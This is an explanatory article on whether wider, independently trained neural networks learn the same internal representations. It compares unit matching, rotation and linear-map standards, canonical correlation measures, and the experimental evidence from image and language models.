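# Does greater width make independently trained neural networks learn the same representations?

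## What it means for two networks to share a representation

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each made up of units (neurons). A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear function (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, a unit is a channel, one small filter that the network applies at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations. The width of a layer is its number of units. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared image classifiers with 96 channels in their first layer and 4,096 units in their widest layers.

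Training starts from random weights, called the initialization, and adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well. Networks trained from different initializations (in practice, different random seeds) end up with different weights but often perform about equally well. Convergent learning, a term Li and colleagues coined in 2015, is the hypothesis that such independently trained networks also learn largely the same features, either as single units or as groups of units that span the same subspace. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) reports that wide convolutional networks learn more similar representations than narrow ones do.

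The answer matters most to interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Such explanations take researchers a lot of time, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and are usually worked out on one trained network. If other networks have the same features, the explanation carries over. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) imagined a "periodic table of visual features" if this is true in the strongest sense. If it is mostly false, they thought, the field would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) warns that much of the effort that goes into small or single models may then be wasted. Between these outcomes, a feature may recur in some training runs but not others, in which case a description found in one run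 need not hold in the next, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes.

### The representation as a matrix

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation in the usual way, as the n-by-d matrix X of the activations of the layer's d units on a fixed set of n inputs. Each row of X describes how the whole layer encodes one input, and each column describes how one unit responds across all the inputs. Most methods for comparing representations first subtract each column's mean.

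*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each unit as the column of n numbers it outputs over n inputs, which is a point in n-dimensional space. A layer is the subspace its units span, meaning every point that can be reached by adding multiples of their columns. A representation in this sense depends on the inputs as well as the network, so two layers that match on photographs of animals might differ on street scenes.

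The matrix for a convolutional layer can be filled in several ways, because each channel has an activation at every image position. Morcos and colleagues averaged each channel over positions, which leaves one number per channel for each image. Raghu and colleagues treated every position as a separate row when they compared the same layer in two networks, and every position of every channel as a separate column when they compared different layers. These choices change n and d, so scores from studies that filled the matrix differently are not directly comparable.

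### Why position in the layer carries no information

The obvious way to compare two networks of equal width is column by column: unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2. This fails even for networks that are identical in every respect that matters. Take a network with a single hidden layer whose activations are h₁, h₂ and so on up to h_d. Its output is the sum

a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_d h_d,

where a_j is the weight leading out of unit j. Now exchange units 1 and 2, and let each keep its own incoming and outgoing weights. The same terms appear in the sum in a different order, and the output stays the same on every possible input.

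The argument extends to deep networks. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result, and the next layer's weights can be reordered to match. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives the short proof, which also covers the channels of convolutional networks. A layer of 96 units has 96 factorial orderings, roughly 10¹⁵⁰, and each gives a network with exactly the same output. Random initialization draws the weights of every unit in a layer from the same distribution, so it favours no ordering over another. A detector for vertical edges might be in position 3 after one training run and position 71 after the next.

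### Reordering, rotation and linear maps

Any comparison of two matrices X and Y therefore has to ignore some differences between them. A difference that a score ignores is called an invariance. Three invariances recur in the literature, and they differ in how strictly they define "same".

The strictest definition is equality up to reordering: Y = XP, where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns of X. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, call one-to-one matching the most stringent notion of similarity. They measure how nearly it holds by finding the ordering that brings the two matrices closest together. A standard algorithm does this without trying every ordering, in time that grows with the cube of the number of units. When equality up to reordering holds, an explanation of a unit in one network also explains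 exactly one unit in the other. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correlated the units of GPT-2 language models from five random initializations over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 1 to 5 percent of the units passed their threshold for having a counterpart.

A weaker requirement is equality up to rotation, Y = XQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. Multiplying by Q rotates the n input points about the origin and may also reflect them, but it preserves every distance and angle between them. Two networks related in this way have exactly the same similarities between inputs, although there may be no unit in one that resembles any unit in the other. They share a space but use different bases, meaning that their individual units stand for different directions in it. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a later similarity score, ignores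 rotation and overall scale but no other linear changes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that equality up to rotation is the right standard for small language models, because the feature directions of two seeds differ but match after a suitable rotation. A researcher could then reuse an explanation of one network for the other, but would have to find the rotation first.

The weakest standard is equality up to an invertible linear map, meaning Y = XA for some invertible matrix A. Such a map may stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another, so it need not preserve distances between inputs. Raghu and colleagues preferred this standard because the next layer uses X only through the product XW, where W is the matrix of that layer's incoming weights. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged, so all later layers compute the same values as before.

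In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accepted the algebra but argued that a similarity score should not ignore every invertible linear map. They pointed out that training is sensitive to scale. In the linear case, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different seeds also have similar dominant directions, so a comparison should take scale into account. A score that ignores every invertible linear map is the same for two networks that match only in their dominant directions as for two that match only in the directions of least variation.

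Which side is right seems to depend on what the answer will be used for. A linear correspondence can be enough for reading information out of a network. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between language models from different families and of very different sizes. They then used the maps to transfer two read-outs from one model to another, one for the sentiment of a review and one for the correctness of an answer. Both worked in the second model, but only when the text used to fit the map resembled the text the read-out was applied to.

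The three standards are nested because every reordering is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is invertible and linear. A pair of networks that meets a strict standard therefore meets the looser ones too, but a pair that fails to match unit by unit may still meet a looser one. Reordering units only relabels the same network, whereas rotating a layer's activations may give values that the layer could not have produced. Rotating the activations of ReLU units, for example, usually yields negative numbers, which ReLU units never output.

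### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures agreement up to an invertible linear map. It finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible with each other. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, with each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own network, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left.

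In symbols, with centered columns, the i-th canonical correlation is

ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ) over all weight vectors wᵢ and vᵢ,

subject to Xwᵢ ⊥ Xwⱼ and Yvᵢ ⊥ Yvⱼ for every earlier j,

where ⊥ means that the two vectors are at right angles, which for centered data is the same as uncorrelated. No search is necessary in practice. Morcos and colleagues describe the standard solution: take the matrix of covariances between the two layers, rescale it so that each layer's own variances become 1 and its own covariances 0, and compute the singular values of the result. These singular values are the canonical correlations. Each lies between 0 and 1, and their plain average is the usual summary score. An invertible linear map applied to either layer leaves all of them unaltered, since the weights wᵢ and vᵢ simply adjust to undo it.

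In an early demonstration of this, Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks with four hidden layers on a toy regression task from different initializations. The most active units of the two networks responded to the data in visibly different ways. But after the researchers discarded the low-variance directions and applied CCA, the leading pairs of directions were almost indistinguishable, apart from a change of sign. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they could reduce a fully connected layer of 512 units to its 25 leading directions with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of a layer's useful content can evidently lie in a few directions that don't correspond to individual units.

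### A worked example with two units

Suppose network A has two units, x₁ and x₂, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network B's two units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Four inputs are enough to compare the two networks.

| Input | A: x₁ | A: x₂ | B: x₁ + x₂ | B: x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

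No unit in A has an exact counterpart in B. The covariance of x₁ with x₁ + x₂ is 1, and their variances are 1 and 2, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three pairings give correlations of 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71. Reordering the units doesn't help, because all four correlations have the same magnitude.

CCA, by contrast, gives the two networks the highest possible score, a mean canonical correlation of 1. B's first unit is exactly the sum of A's two units, so the first canonical correlation is 1. B's second unit is exactly A's first unit minus A's second. It is uncorrelated with B's first unit, as CCA requires, so the second canonical correlation is also 1. B is A rotated by 45 degrees, reflected and uniformly enlarged. If B's first unit were multiplied by ten, the two networks would no longer match up to rotation, reflection and overall scale, but both canonical correlations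 would remain 1.

Now replace B's second unit with noise that is independent of everything in A. The first canonical correlation is still 1, because both networks still contain x₁ + x₂. The second is 0, because only x₁ − x₂ remains in A and only noise remains in B, so the mean falls to 0.5. (With real data, the noise would correlate slightly with A by chance.) Two directions that each correlate at 0.5 would give the same mean, even though the networks would then share no direction exactly. A plain mean also weights all directions equally, however much of a network's activity they account for, so Morcos and colleagues used a weighted mean, projection-weighted CCA, in their study of width.

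The example also shows that such a score is only loosely related to what the networks output. Suppose the task is to output x₁ + x₂. Network A can do this by adding its two units, and the noisy version of B can do it by copying its first unit and giving the noise a weight of zero. Their outputs are then identical on every input, but their mean canonical correlation is 0.5. If the noiseless B outputs its second unit instead, the score between the hidden layers is 1, but on input 1 network A outputs 2 and network B outputs 0.

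Width raises two separate questions. The first is whether the representations of independently trained networks agree more as the layers get wider, and by which standard of sameness. The second is whether any such agreement shows that the networks compute in the same way. Klabunde and colleagues doubt that representational and functional similarity generally go together. They allow only the inference that if two networks behave differently, and the final classification layer does not account for the whole difference, their representations must differ at some layer.

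## Four AlexNets compared unit by unit, and the same test on wide networks

The convergent-learning hypothesis comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained four AlexNets, each from a different random initialization, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. The original version left out some connections between layers so that it could run on two graphics processors, and this forced its units into groups. Li and colleagues restored the missing connections so that any grouping they found would come from training. The four networks ranked the correct class first for 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 percent of the validation images, so any differences between their features are differences between about equally good solutions.

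Li and colleagues ran the whole validation set through the networks and correlated each unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another. In convolutional layers, every image position counted as a separate observation. For conv1, which has 96 channels, this gives a 96-by-96 table of correlations. Correlation ignores scale, so two edge detectors count as the same even if one produces values ten times larger than the other. Correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line, so they repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one unit's activation from another's, whatever form the relationship takes. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

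### One partner for each unit

Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. Matching with replacement gives each unit in network 1 its most correlated unit in network 2, even if that unit already has a partner. Matching without replacement pairs every unit exactly once, in the way that maximizes total correlation.

For most units, particularly those with good partners, both methods gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have different numbers of units for the same feature. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching must pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

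When a unit could be matched more than once, the best pairs in conv1 had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Li and colleagues also counted the units in network 1 that did not correlate above 0.5 with any unit in network 2.

| Layer | Channels | Units with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

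A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold. At that level, one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance, so a matched unit may still have a rather poor counterpart. Li and colleagues concluded that some features recur reliably across networks while others appear in only some of them.

The experiment can't show an effect of width, because each layer had the same number of units in all four networks. Comparing layers of different widths doesn't isolate the effect either, because they also differ in depth. Depth does matter at a fixed width. The unmatched share rises from 63 percent in conv3 to 92 percent in conv4, which both have 384 channels, and from 37 percent in conv2 to 75 percent in conv5, which both have 256.

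### Several partners for each unit

A unit without a partner may still carry information that the other network has, as in the two-unit example of the previous section. To look for such cases, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicts every unit of a layer in network 2 from all the units of the same layer in network 1. The training minimized

(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the map's weights).

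The second term is a sparsity penalty. As λ grows, it pushes more weights to exactly zero, so each prediction uses fewer units.

In the first two layers, the penalty raised the average error only slightly. The conv1 error was 0.170 without a penalty and 0.172 with λ at 0.001, when most weights were already zero. The conv2 error rose from 0.372 to 0.392. With the settings that Li and colleagues preferred, it took an average of 4.7 units from the other network to predict a conv1 unit and 2.5 to predict a conv2 unit. The sparser conv1 map was less accurate, with an error of 0.235.

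They then used the conv1 map to group the units of both networks, joining the units with the largest prediction weights first. Most of the smallest groups held one unit from each network. Somewhat larger groups held several from each. In one such group, four units from each network appeared to span the same four-dimensional subspace. These groups are the basis for the paper's best-known conclusion, that independently trained networks share small subspaces but the basis vectors within them differ.

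The evidence for this conclusion comes from the layers nearest the image. From conv3 upward, the map performed poorly even with no penalty, and Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand why. The heaviest penalties, which leave a map almost nothing to predict from, gave errors of about 0.5 in every layer. With no penalty, conv4 and conv5 still had errors of 0.478 and 0.484, so those maps predicted hardly anything.

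This could mean that the deeper features are unique to each network, or that the fitting failed. A mild penalty lowered the conv4 error from 0.478 to 0.423, which hints at a fitting problem, because a fully optimized map should do best on its own training data with no penalty. The unpenalized map had probably either stopped short of its optimum or overfitted.

### Matching whole sets of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these partly heuristic searches with an exact definition. (John Hopcroft is an author of both papers.) Take a set X of units from one network and a set Y from the same layer of another, and write z_x for the column of activations of unit x. The two sets match within a tolerance ε if

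dist(z_x, span Y) ≤ ε‖z_x‖ for every x in X, and

dist(z_y, span X) ≤ ε‖z_y‖ for every y in Y,

where span Y is the subspace that Y's units span, and dist is the ordinary distance to the nearest point in it. In words, each set can reproduce every unit of the other to within a fraction ε of that unit's length. With ε at zero, the two sets span exactly the same subspace.

The union of two matches is also a match, so every pair of layers has a unique largest one. To find it, a short procedure starts with all units of both layers and repeatedly drops any unit that the remaining units of the other network cannot reproduce within the tolerance, until no more can be dropped. The share of units left measures the overall similarity of the layers. Wang and colleagues also looked for "simple matches", which cannot be formed by combining smaller matches. If two networks agreed unit by unit, each simple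 match would contain one unit from each network.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several architectures, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers very few units belonged to any match, and in the deeper networks the share was almost zero. The share was higher in layers near the input and sometimes in those near the output, but small simple matches were rare there too, and the agreement involved large sets of units at once. Wang and colleagues attributed this agreement to the first layers processing the same images through filters with few parameters, and to the last layers having to lead to nearly the same correct answers.

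These results suggest much less similarity between networks than Li and colleagues found, partly because the two studies use different criteria for a match. For a single pair of centered units with correlation r, the relative distance is √(1 − r²), so a pair at Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 would match only with a tolerance of 0.87 or more.

Under this definition, a shared direction also doesn't count unless whole units fit into the shared subspace. In the noisy version of the two-unit example, the networks share the direction x₁ + x₂, but B can't reproduce x₁ or x₂ with an error below about 0.71 of that unit's length. At any smaller tolerance, both of A's units are excluded, which leaves B's units nothing to match, so the score is zero. The networks could therefore share a good deal of content in the middle layers despite the low scores there. Wang and colleagues themselves asked whether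 subspace matching is the right measure, and they didn't vary width either.

### Whether wide networks share a basis

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, did vary it. They used ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network (a kind in which each block of layers adds its output to its input), and widened it in steps up to 32 times. At each width they trained two networks on CIFAR-10 from independent initializations, with independently shuffled training data. Then they found the reordering of units that gave the highest total covariance between partners,

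max over orderings p of Σᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Y_p(i)),

where Xᵢ is unit i of the first network and Y_p(i) is its partner in the second. They averaged the resulting score, which they call permutation-correlation, over all layers. It would approach 1 if the two networks were the same up to reordering.

The score stayed nearly constant from the narrowest network to the widest. Brown and colleagues note that at infinite width the initialization has no effective randomness left, so the units would have to agree. The nearly constant score suggests that even the 32-fold network is very far from that regime. Each unit in a wider layer also has more candidate partners, which should raise its best match slightly by chance alone, so the score seems unlikely to be masking a real increase.

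At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks had a higher permutation-correlation than two trained ones. Wang and colleagues had also seen some similarity between untrained networks, and attributed it to both networks drawing their many units from the same random distribution. Brown and colleagues interpreted their result as evidence against convergent learning at the level of units. That result need not contradict the 2018 report that wider networks agree more, because the canonical correlations used there do not depend on the basis. Two wide networks could share more of a subspace even if their units correspond to different directions within it.

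A network might also work equally well in any basis, in which case the lack of agreement would be unsurprising. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network that reached 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They randomly rotated the first layer's sums before the nonlinear function, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn. In a network without nonlinear functions, the later layers could undo each rotation, but in this network they could not. Accuracy fell considerably, about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. So the choice of basis greatly affects performance, but many different bases seem to work equally well.

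Two networks can get closer to a common basis if they share their first layers. Brown and colleagues trained a network, copied its early blocks into a second network, froze them there, and trained the remaining layers from a new initialization. Freezing just two blocks raised the permutation-correlation significantly in the later layers, both for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet. (A transformer is an architecture that first came into use for text; a vision transformer applies it to patches of an image.)

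The researchers had suspected that residual connections, which carry a layer's values forward unchanged, were passing the frozen basis along. But a modified ResNet-20 with an entirely linear residual path behaved much like the ordinary one, which is evidence against that linear path as the cause. In ResNet-20s of four and eight times the usual width, freezing gave about the same permutation-correlation. The procedure lets researchers obtain networks with comparable units with little extra compute, but they are no longer independently trained in the sense the convergent-learning hypothesis requires.

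### The straight line between two trained networks

A separate line of research had given the impression that wide networks do become the same up to reordering. It concerns linear mode connectivity. Write all the weights of two trained networks as long lists θ₁ and θ₂, and consider the networks in between,

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two originals. The barrier is how far the loss (or error rate) along this line rises above that of the two trained networks. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

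Averaging makes little sense when unit 3 is an edge detector in one network and a colour detector in the other, so researchers usually reorder the units first. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* describes a widely used method, Git Re-Basin, which searches for orderings that make all the weights of two networks match as closely as possible. Earlier studies cited by Brown and colleagues found that, after reordering, the barrier on CIFAR-10 fell below 2 percentage points of error in wide networks. On ImageNet the barrier also fell with width but remained large.

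If two networks were identical up to reordering, the barrier between them would vanish once their units were reordered, but a vanishing barrier would not prove that they were identical. Brown and colleagues argue that much of the drop in the barrier has another cause. In the same networks whose permutation-correlation stayed flat, the barrier fell as width grew, both after reordering and with the units left in their original, unrelated order. Averaging the weights throws off the statistics that the networks use to normalize their activations, and an earlier study missed the drop without reordering because it did not recompute them.

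Brown and colleagues then averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. The loss of accuracy again shrank with width, even though a random network has no learned features to share. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights better, and an unrelated second network acts as noise. A falling barrier therefore makes the units look more similar than they are.

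The same caution applies to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), which sets a harder test. It trains three networks, A, B and C, and reorders the units of A and B separately to match C. If the three networks differed only in the order of their units, A and B would then match each other too, without being aligned directly. Under this procedure, the barrier between A and B fell with width but stayed higher than when they were aligned directly. The paper suggests that the matching algorithms may be at fault, and takes the trend as support for the conjecture that far wider networks would pass. But the barrier also falls with width between networks whose units are in arbitrary order, so the trend alone can't show that the units are converging.

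### Three standards of sameness on one set of networks

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found modest but real unit-level agreement, although the flat curve in the wide ResNets might suggest that it is negligible. They compared pairs of image classifiers trained from two seeds, for two residual networks (ResNet18 and ResNet50) and two plainer convolutional ones (VGG16 and VGG19). For each layer they fitted three kinds of map from one network to the other: a reordering of units, an orthogonal map, and an unrestricted linear map. They scored each map by the correlation between the mapped activations and the actual ones, averaged over five splits of the data.

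Linear maps scored highest, then orthogonal maps, then reorderings. This order is expected, because every reordering is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is linear. Orthogonal maps did nearly as well as linear ones, which suggests that the networks differ mostly by a rotation and that stretching adds little. Reorderings did clearly worse. By all three standards, agreement was highest in the early layers and declined with depth.

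To see how much the individual units matter, Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activations and searched again for the best reordering. A random rotation keeps all the information in a layer but destroys any special role its units have. If the score stayed the same, the original units would be no better matched than arbitrary directions. The table gives the lowest and highest reordering scores among the layers of each ImageNet network.

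| Network | Original units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

The original units match better than rotated ones, so networks trained from different seeds partly share a basis. But the rotated scores are far from zero, so a good part of the apparent matching between units would also appear for arbitrary directions. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and in at least one layer of ResNet50 the rotated version scored slightly higher.

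Kapoor and colleagues attribute the shared basis to ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative. If a layer's activations could take every non-negative combination of values, the only orthogonal matrices that would keep them all non-negative are permutation matrices, so ReLU would rule out all other rotations. With real data the activations fill a smaller region, and some other rotations might remain possible. The explanation fits the results for vision transformers, which use a different nonlinear function. In those networks, reordering scored the same before and after a random rotation, and Kapoor and colleagues found no sign of a shared basis. They looked only at the representation of one special token that collects information about the whole image, so they did not test whether the hidden units elsewhere in the transformer match.

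Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Brown and colleagues about the effect of training. In Kapoor and colleagues' study, untrained networks scored lower than trained ones by all three standards, including reordering. The two teams used different networks, data and scores, and it's unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement. Width is one possible explanation, since Brown and colleagues also saw training raise agreement in their narrowest networks, but Kapoor and colleagues did not vary width. Their finding that units match better than rotated directions is compatible with a match that doesn't change with width.

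Most of the alignment in Kapoor and colleagues' networks appeared during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), long before accuracy peaked. This counts against the idea that networks converge because few solutions reach high accuracy. They think the shared images and architecture matter more. They also tested the networks on 17 altered sets of images, such as sketches and silhouettes. The early layers agreed about as well as before, but the later layers agreed less, especially on the image sets where accuracy fell most.

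### Units that recur across language models

The gap between units and subspaces is clearer in language models. Kapoor and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. As in the image networks, orthogonal maps aligned the models almost as well as unrestricted linear maps, and reordering the units aligned them less well. Agreement peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of training and then levelled off or declined slightly, even though the models kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

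The most detailed evidence on single units is the GPT-2 comparison in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues. For each unit in one model, they found the highest correlation with any unit in another model, then subtracted the highest correlation with any direction in a randomly rotated version of that other model's layers. They counted a unit as universal if this difference, averaged over the four other models, exceeded 0.5. This criterion is much stricter than the threshold of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used, because it excludes matches that arbitrary directions would also produce.

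In one GPT2-medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 units (1.27 percent) passed the test, compared with 4.16 percent in GPT2-small and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160m. These figures don't isolate the effect of width, because the models also differ in depth and training data. GPT2-medium has wider layers than GPT2-small and a lower share of passing units, but Pythia-160m has a similarly low share with layers only as wide as those of GPT2-small.

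The units that do recur are unusual in that they are inactive on most inputs and respond strongly to a few. Most have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular letter, one to a comma in the preceding position, and another to medical text. A unit with a close counterpart in one other seed generally had one in all of them, which suggests that certain features get a dedicated unit in every training run.

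*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, traces such units through training. They appear early and become more numerous, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80 percent of those present at one checkpoint are still universal at later ones. They make up a small part of each network, but disabling them significantly raised the loss and changed the models' predictions.

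Two models trained from different seeds could represent the same features even if almost none of their units match, so the low share of matching units does not imply that the remaining features differ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and a single unit then responds to several unrelated features. A rotation like the one in the two-unit example can also make a single unit respond to several features, even when their directions don't overlap.

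Researchers therefore often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. The size of this dictionary is sometimes called the autoencoder's width, and it is independent of the model's width. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, increased the dictionary from 512 to 131,072 entries on two fixed models that turn text into vectors. About 70 percent of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger one. This is evidence that features are stable as the dictionary grows, but it does not show whether wider models agree more, because the models stayed the same.

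Peng and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on the same model learn different features even when they differ only in their random seed. When the dictionaries of two language models differ, some of the difference may therefore come from the autoencoders.

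## Thirteen widths on CIFAR-10: the canonical correlation evidence

Canonical correlation analysis gives one correlation for each dimension of the narrower layer, so comparing two wide layers can produce hundreds of correlations. To tell whether wide networks learn more similar representations than narrow ones, researchers have to reduce each list to a single score, which they can reasonably do in more than one way.

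### From a list of correlations to one distance

Raghu and colleagues called their method singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It starts with a singular value decomposition of each layer, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept the leading directions that together account for 99 percent of the variance, discarded the rest, and applied CCA to what was left. The score is the plain average

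ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c,

where c is the number of directions left in the smaller of the two reduced layers.

They gave an example of why truncation helps. Layer A has 50 directions, and layers B and C have 200 each, including all 50 of A's. B's other 150 directions are noise, while C's other 150 are useful features that A lacks. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 both for A with B and for A with C. Truncation would cut B to about 50 directions and leave C at 200. The averages would still be equal, since c is 50 either way, but the number of remaining directions would distinguish the two cases.

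Morcos and colleagues thought that a plain average still underestimates similarity, because networks don't rely on all of a layer's directions. To check this, they compared layers partway through training with the same layers at the end. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled most by an early point in training stayed stable for the rest of it, while the 100 that had settled least kept changing. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unstable directions are probably noise that the network does not need.

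Their replacement, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), weights each correlation by how much of the layer's activity lies along its direction. It takes four steps:

1. Run CCA, and write the first layer's canonical directions as columns h₁, …, h_c, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.
2. For each direction, add up the sizes of its inner products with the columns of the layer's units z₁, …, z_a: α̃ᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|.
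3. Divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1: αᵢ = α̃ᵢ / Σₖ α̃ₖ.
4. Subtract the weighted average from 1 to get a distance: d = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ.

The noisy version of the two-unit example shows the effect. Network A has units x₁ and x₂, and network B has one unit for x₁ + x₂ and one for unrelated noise. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their plain average is 0.5. If B's noise column is a tenth as long as its x₁ + x₂ column, weights taken from B are 10/11 for the shared direction and 1/11 for the noise, and the distance is 0.09. If the weights come from A instead, both directions get one half, because A's activity is equally strong along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the distance is 0.5.

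The distance therefore depends on which layer supplies the weights, which is why Morcos and colleagues call it a pseudo-distance. Unlike the canonical correlations, it also depends on scale. If B's noise unit were ten times larger, the distance measured from B would rise from 0.09 to 0.5. An invertible linear map can change the weights, so PWCCA is not fully invariant to such maps.

Morcos and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of artificial layers with 200 units and 2,000 data points. The layers shared between 20 and 199 dimensions, and the rest were independent noise. As the shared part shrank, the plain average increasingly understated it. SVCCA did somewhat better, and PWCCA stayed largely stable. They made the noise weaker than the signal, which suits a measure that gives weak directions little weight. They defended this choice by noting that removing a network's smallest weights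 does little harm.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Morcos and colleagues asked why the weighting was necessary if truncation already removes the noise. SVCCA's middling performance on the artificial layers partly answers this, but real networks have no known true similarity to check either score against.

### Five networks at each width

The width experiment used a network with eleven convolutional layers, of 64, 64, 128, 128, 128, 256, 256, 256, 512, 512 and 512 filters (channels). Morcos and colleagues multiplied all eleven filter counts by the same factor, using thirteen factors from 0.25 to 7. At each width they trained five networks on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations and measured the PWCCA distance between networks of the same width. They also measured this distance between untrained networks.

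| | Factor 0.25 | Factor 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Filters in the first layer | 16 | 448 |
| Filters in the final convolutional layer | 128 | 3,584 |
| Distance before training | about 0.67 | about 0.63 |
| Distance after training | about 0.47 | about 0.28 |

The distance between trained networks fell substantially as width grew. Untrained networks also became slightly more alike, but this trend flattened past roughly 1,000 filters. Training reduced the distance by about 0.20 in the narrowest networks and about 0.35 in the widest, so most of the width effect comes from training. Even the widest networks were some distance from being linear transformations of one another.

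Cosine and Euclidean distance showed no such trend, but both depend on the arbitrary order of the units, which would hide any agreement. Brown and colleagues also found no trend in their wide ResNets, and unit order can't explain that result because they searched for the best reordering first. Together, the experiments suggest that wider networks share more of a subspace but not more of a basis, although the two teams used different architectures.

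Later work has found the same trend with other measures, including CKA. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) describes an experiment with a fixed amount of data in which the linear similarity between trained models rose strongly as the number of hidden units increased from 64 to 8,192. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports that wider networks had more similar representations on synthetic data. The trend seems fairly secure, at least for small models, but its cause is harder to establish.

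### Random labels and learning rates at a fixed width

Morcos and colleagues also ran two experiments at a constant width, and these show that other conditions of training affect agreement too.

The random-label experiment used two groups of five networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 images. One group was trained with the true labels and the other with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five networks. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing the images, so what it learns doesn't help it classify new ones. Both groups reached a training loss near zero.

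In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, regardless of their training labels. This makes sense if any network that processes photographs needs similar edge detectors. In the later layers, networks trained on true labels were much more similar to each other than networks that had memorized random labels were. Two memorizing networks were about as different from each other as a memorizing network was from one trained on true labels, even though the two had learned the same random labels. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018), a blog post about the paper, gives the intuition that there are many ways to memorize a dataset but fewer ways to learn something that works on new images.

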